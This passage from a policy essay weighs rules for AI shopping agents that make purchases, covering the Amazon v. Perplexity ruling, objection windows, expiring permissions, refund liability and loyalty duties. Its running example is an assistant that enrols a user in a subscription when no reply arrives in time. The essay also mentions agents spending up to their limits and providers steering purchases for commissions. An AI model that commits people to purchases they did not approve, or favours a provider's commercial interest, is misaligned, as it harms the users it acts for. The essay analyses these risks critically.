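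In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its California equivalent. Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, on the ground that the user's permission to enter the account was no substitute for Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), decided on August 4, vacated the injunction. The appeals court reasoned as follows:

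1. The federal act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, which means a person or a company.
2. The Assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon.
3. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. They receive screenshots from the user's computer.
4. On these facts, the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity does not.

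The court added that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary users into accomplices to a crime because of the browser they had chosen.

The judges limited this ruling to the word "access" and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, for instance in tort. The ruling calls the agent a tool and treats the visit as the user's, so a seller might cite it against a user who disputes an order. But it doesn't settle whether the user agreed to buy anything, since a person can enter a shop, with or without software, without agreeing to a purchase.

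The ruling also protects users less than it seems to. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could therefore ban agents in those terms and close the accounts of customers who use them, as Resy has said it will. The case has gone back to the district court, where Amazon can try to build a stronger record.

Perplexity says Amazon wanted to suppress a product that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Amazon said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the appeals court found the evidence of harm weak. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argued in a brief that letting website owners police the tools people use to reach their sites would undermine competition. That concern is fair because Amazon has its own shopping agents.

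### Relying on existing law

The simplest option is to add no new rules. Under existing US law, the user in the cat food example would probably have a contract with the seller, but could argue that the seller did not get the express informed consent that ROSCA requires. The user might also have a claim against the assistant's provider.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, favors this option. In April 2026 he told lawmakers that the agency should use its existing powers and not become an overarching regulator of AI (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). At a Reuters event on September 25, he repeated that this was not the time for new laws. If lawmakers did write some, he said, they shouldn't listen only to the established companies about how those companies would like to be regulated.

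Ferguson also said that treating agents as people helps companies avoid responsibility. He said nobody would ask what to do about the tool "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," and added that "audit trails tell the real story." In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan infers from the remark about audit trails a de facto federal standard under which companies need records of who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. The FTC has not adopted this standard, which is a columnist's interpretation of a conference remark.

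The remark about tools works well if a user says "join this plan." It is less helpful for the cat food plan, because the user said only "keep the house supplied" and the provider built the software that turned those words into a subscription, so both had some part in telling the tool what to do. An audit trail would accurately record the instruction, the notice and the lack of a reply, but the user and the provider could still disagree about whether these amounted to permission.

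Others share Ferguson's preference. The CMA's paper rejects "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" of AI as wrong for the UK. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) argues that most of the risks, such as fraud and unauthorized transactions, are familiar from digital payments. It quotes Jodie Kelley, head of a trade association for payment companies, as telling Congress that existing principles of authorization, consent and liability apply to agents. Stanford Law School's *Agentic GenAI Transaction Systems*, a research project, starts from the hypothesis that the electronic transactions acts can handle many of the problems. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* disagrees, pointing out that existing systems for resolving disputes depend on knowing who took part and what they intended.

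Legislators have done little so far about purchases by AI agents. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI itself caused the harm, as PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) explains. The law removes a defense but creates no new claim, so the cat food user would still have to show that the provider had done something wrong. The *Study Committees* page of the Uniform Law Commission, which wrote the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, lists projects on payment fraud and on subscription services for motor vehicles, but neither would revise that act.

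The history of subscriptions gives some support to both sides. The FTC won refunds for children's in-app purchases under a general ban on unfair practices, without a special statute. But the same ban was in force throughout the decade when the discount clubs enrolled 30 million people, and Congress eventually had to prohibit data pass specifically.

The better argument for waiting is that Muse and Dots came out only in September 2026, and nobody has published figures on how many unwanted commitments they make. A rule tailored to this year's products may soon be obsolete. The FTC wrote its 1973 rule for book clubs, for example, and by 2024 that rule covered about 25 sellers.

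### Asking again before a recurring charge

A stricter rule would require the user's explicit approval each time, before an agent deals with a new seller or starts a recurring charge. The cat food assistant could reorder a bag from the usual shop without asking. It could propose the $15 plan, but it couldn't start the plan at 6 p.m. without a reply, and the user could still answer after the flight.

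*Position Paper DFA* (2025), by the Portuguese consumer group DECO, calls for explicit consent in automated contracts because people are often unaware that they have made one. It contributes to the debate on the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, the most obvious place for a binding European rule. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), by the think tank CERRE, recommends that the act fill gaps and simplify existing rules, which leaves less room for new duties. The CMA's paper lists mandatory confirmation of "high-risk actions" among the safeguards for its hypothetical assistant, but only as an illustration.

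The European Law Institute, an independent nonprofit that drafts proposals for European legislation, makes the most detailed case for the opposite approach. In its interim report *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023), the Institute considered whether consumers should approve an agent's contracts or only have the chance to object. It preferred an objection window because people use an agent to automate the work. A phone app would announce the contract and give the consumer a short time to stop it. Otherwise, the contract would remain binding.

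The cat food user would therefore owe the money under the interim report, unless national law on mistake helped. The institute's final model rules, which its members adopted in April 2025, are more flexible. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) says that under Article 6, providers must build in either confirmation or a chance to object, or let consumers opt out entirely. The rules have no legal force, but Twigg-Flesner (2025), one of their drafters, recommends them in *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law* as a template for the UK.

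The institute is right that a person who must approve everything has delegated very little, and that constant requests lead to reflexive approval. If a law required 480 approvals a year, there would be a signed record of each one, but the user would have given most of them without reading the requests.

These are good objections to asking about everything, but they are weaker against asking about subscriptions. In the earlier example, a reply costs the user 5 cents and a delay costs 50 cents. The user wants 95 percent of the proposals and sees 80 percent of the messages in time, so asking costs about 13 cents per proposal on average. If the agent doesn't ask, the 1 proposal in 100 that is both unwanted and unseen goes ahead.

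| What the agent proposes | Cost of asking | Expected loss if silence counts as a yes |
|---|---|---|
| One $15 bag | 13 cents | 15 cents, or less if the user can return it |
| A $15 monthly plan with a free first month, never cancelled | 13 cents | $1.65 over the first year |

For the plan, asking is worth more than twelve times what it costs. For a single bag, it is worth about what it costs, and buying from a new seller changes that little unless the seller is dishonest. The rule is therefore well supported for recurring charges but less so for new sellers, where a price threshold might work better. Few households start more than a handful of subscriptions a year, so people would probably get few enough requests to read them.

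An intermediate design would keep the objection window but start it only when the user opens the notice. That would protect both the user on the plane and someone who never opens notices, for whom it would have the same effect as a requirement to say yes.

### Permissions that run out

With a standing permission, the user decides in advance what the assistant may agree to. The cat food user might allow "cat food from these two shops, up to $20 a month, no subscriptions, until the end of March." The assistant could then buy a bag at any hour without sending a notice, but it could not sign up for the subscription plan.

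The European Law Institute's interim report would let consumers set and revise the limits their assistants work under, and pause an assistant or switch it off. The provider would have to disclose any limits it had set itself, such as allowing a smart refrigerator to order only from certain shops. Companies would have fairly little reason to object, since Google's AP2 protocol and Muse already let users limit permissions.

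The older cases suggest two details a rule would need. Apple's settlement required the company to explain what a parent's advance consent covered and how long it lasted, so a limit buried in the settings wouldn't be enough. A price cap also has to count future charges, or a free trial will pass as a $0 purchase. It could count what the user would pay by doing nothing for a year, which would make the cat food plan a $165 commitment.

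An expiry date on an assistant's permission doesn't end the subscriptions the assistant has already started. If the assistant joins the plan in February under a permission that ends in March, it can no longer buy anything in April, but the seller keeps charging. To prevent this, the payment details would have to expire with the permission, for example through a card number that works only until then. Einav and colleagues' study of replaced cards shows that this works well for ending forgotten subscriptions. It also ends some that people want, since about a fifth of the accounts that stopped paying later returned. A lapsed card doesn't cancel the contract either, so the seller could still send a bill.

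If the permission renews unless the user objects, it is itself a kind of negative option, and the assistant's provider now relies on the user's silence. Requiring the user to actively renew it every three months would mean four requests a year, which seems tolerable for an assistant that controls a bank card.

The main objection is that people are not good at writing such rules. In the experiment on permission policies, participants who wrote their own policies allowed more overreach than those who approved each action. Agents also tend to spend up to whatever limit they are given. A cap still limits the damage, however badly the user or the assistant chooses. With a cap of $20 a month for three months, including any subscriptions, the user can lose at most $60.

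### Time to undo an order

A right to reverse lets the user consider a commitment after the agent has made it, so it interferes with delegation less than any request for approval. It also avoids an argument about what the user's instructions meant, because the user doesn't need a reason to reverse the commitment.

The European Law Institute considered a grace period for contracts made by agents, in addition to the EU's existing 14-day right to withdraw, but decided against it because the two would mostly overlap. It would rather review the list of contracts that the existing right excludes. The list includes hotel bookings for fixed dates, and an agent that plans trips can make a costly mistake with these.

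For the cat food plan, though, the existing right to withdraw has a serious gap. Under the *Sofatutor* decision, the 14 days would normally end about halfway through the free month, before the user had seen a charge. A second withdrawal period depends on whether the seller clearly explained the later price, and it is uncertain what counts as a clear explanation when the assistant read the page and the user did not. The interim report would keep the seller's duty to inform the consumer and have the information reach the consumer and the assistant at the same time, perhaps with the notice that lets the consumer object.

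The UK's new subscription rules handle this better by giving consumers a second 14-day period to cancel after a trial converts. A rule for AI agents could go a little further and start the period when the user opens a message listing the agent's new commitments. Otherwise, the right to cancel would mainly help people who check their statements. A two-week right wouldn't do much for the forgetful subscribers in the newspaper experiment.

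The strongest objection to a right to cancel agents' orders comes from sellers, who would have to take back a bag of cat food because someone else's software misinterpreted a customer's instructions. At the webinar on the model rules, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised a similar concern about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. If agents' orders led to many more returns, shops might raise prices or refuse to deal with agents. In the United States, which has no general right to cancel online purchases, the new right would also give users of agents a protection that people who do their own shopping lack. Making the agent's provider pay for return postage and spoiled goods would partly answer the sellers' objection.

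### Making the provider pay

Under a liability rule, the cat food seller could keep its contract and the provider of the assistant would refund the user's $15 charges. The interim report reached this result by attributing everything the assistant did to the consumer, so that sellers could rely on the order. If the assistant acted in a way nobody had anticipated, it had failed to perform as the provider's contract with the consumer required, and the provider would be liable.

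Article 22 of the final model rules goes further by limiting attribution itself when the assistant departs from what the consumer could reasonably expect, so the seller may have no contract to enforce. The rules, set out in the European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, also address the provider's liability to third parties. If that liability covers a seller's losses, the seller would have a solvent party to sue. The CMA's paper similarly lists liability for acts "outside customer instructions" among its illustrative safeguards.

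Liability changes the provider's incentives without requiring a particular design. When the provider earned $1 an order, shortening the objection window brought in about $7 per user. If it had to refund $15 for each unwanted order, the same change would cost it about $108. Refunding subscriptions would cost it even more. The five unwanted plans in the earlier example cost the user $825 in their first year, far more than the $240 the provider earns from a user on a $20 plan. The provider would soon start asking users for a yes before signing them up for a subscription, even if no law required it.

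Reputation is a poor substitute for such a rule, since it didn't stop well-known retailers from working with the discount clubs. Refunds alone also deter little when few people claim them. Someone who loses $15 won't hire a lawyer, so the rule would need a cheap procedure, perhaps a refund button in the assistant.

The user would also need evidence, most of which sits on the provider's servers, so Ferguson's audit trails would be useful. A workable rule might make the provider refund any order for which its records show neither an approval nor a standing permission that plainly covers it. For example, "Keep the house supplied" doesn't plainly cover a subscription, and the provider, unlike the seller, could have cleared up the doubt by asking the user one question.

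Providers may try to escape liability through their terms of service. PYMNTS quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit as saying that contracts between businesses and their AI suppliers "do not bind consumers or regulators". A consumer who has accepted the provider's own terms is in a weaker position, so a statute would have to make the refund impossible to waive.

Tang thought some of the model rules might burden providers too heavily and discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official who works on the digital transition, also warned at the webinar that some provisions may go too far. The concern is most convincing for small companies. A large provider can spread the cost of errors over millions of users, whereas a new one could fail after a single bad software update. The institute scales the obligations to the size of the business, but the user loses $15 in either case.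 Insurance, which the webinar also discussed, may be a better answer than a lower standard.

### Whose interests the agent serves

A human agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty, and some scholars would extend that duty to companies. *Fiduciary Boilerplate* argues that relationships between consumers and companies in the information age already have the characteristics of fiduciary relationships, and that courts could imply the duty into consumer contracts.

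For the cat food plan, a duty of loyalty would bar the provider from choosing the $15 plan over a cheaper one to earn a commission. The duty would also apply to the notice. If the assistant had booked the user's flight and then set a deadline during it, the provider would have to justify the timing. No other option deals directly with that kind of conduct.

The CMA's paper warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and that steering may become harder to see as agents learn more about each person. The European Law Institute addressed the same problem but did not propose a duty to serve only the consumer. Its interim report considered full disclosure of conflicts of interest more workable, because the maker of a smart device or the operator of a platform will usually have its own commercial interests. The final rules cover conflicts of interest in Articles 12 and 15, and they require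 providers who learn that a seller is a problem to warn users.

American law doesn't plainly impose such a duty on providers of AI agents, although existing rules may prohibit some disloyal conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks that a provider may violate antitrust or consumer protection law if it charges sellers to be listed or favors its own goods. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts an AI system's answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. Distorting answers for undisclosed commercial purposes seems to raise the same problem, but the proposal isn't about purchases.

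Disclosure has a poor record with subscriptions. JustAnswer's website gave some information about the monthly charge, but the FTC alleges that too few customers could have noticed it. A line in the assistant's setup saying "partners may pay us" would probably work no better. Showing the commission beside each proposal might help more, although people could learn to ignore that too.

However, loyalty is a vague standard, and it is hard to prove that an assistant preferred a plan for the wrong reason, especially when tests show that agents often take the first offer they receive. A complete ban on commissions would be easier to enforce, but providers would charge users more, and many people may prefer a free assistant with some bias to an impartial one at $20 a month. A narrower rule could forbid providers to collect a fee on any order that went through because nobody replied. This would still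 allow ordinary commissions but remove the $7 reward for a shorter window.

### Letting an agent cancel

Lawmakers could extend New York City's cancellation standard, which the annulled federal rule shared, to agents. If the cat food seller lets an assistant join the plan in four seconds, it would have to let an assistant cancel as quickly, without sending the user to a phone line.

Such rules do little for people who forget, but an assistant can keep track for them, so the rules should achieve more once agents are common. They might also reduce the need for some of the other protections, since an unwanted plan that software cancels after a month costs the user at most $15.

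Sellers could defeat the rule by keeping agents out, and the Amazon ruling lets them try this through their terms of service. A principle in the European Law Institute's interim report would bar traders from prohibiting digital assistants in a general, arbitrary or unjustified way, or from using technical barriers to the same effect. It would also require traders to make their sites usable by software, for example by giving information in machine-readable form. It would allow clearly defined exceptions, such as preventing manipulation.

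In return, the agent would have to identify itself, as Amazon wanted Comet's Assistant to do. The two duties depend on each other. A seller that can recognize an agent can easily block it, so requiring agents to identify themselves would hurt users if sellers were free to refuse them. But a seller that must admit agents but can't recognize them has no way to apply any of the exceptions, or to tell a customer's assistant from a thief with a stolen password.

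TechNet wants sellers to be able to verify a customer's identity before cancelling, which is reasonable for some services. If an assistant cancels a cat food plan by mistake, the customer can restart it in a minute. But if it cancels a home insurance policy, the house may be uninsured until somebody notices, and if it cancels a phone plan, the customer can lose their phone number. In cases like these, a seller could ask the customer to confirm the cancellation personally, as long as it asks for the same confirmation when an agent signs the customer up.
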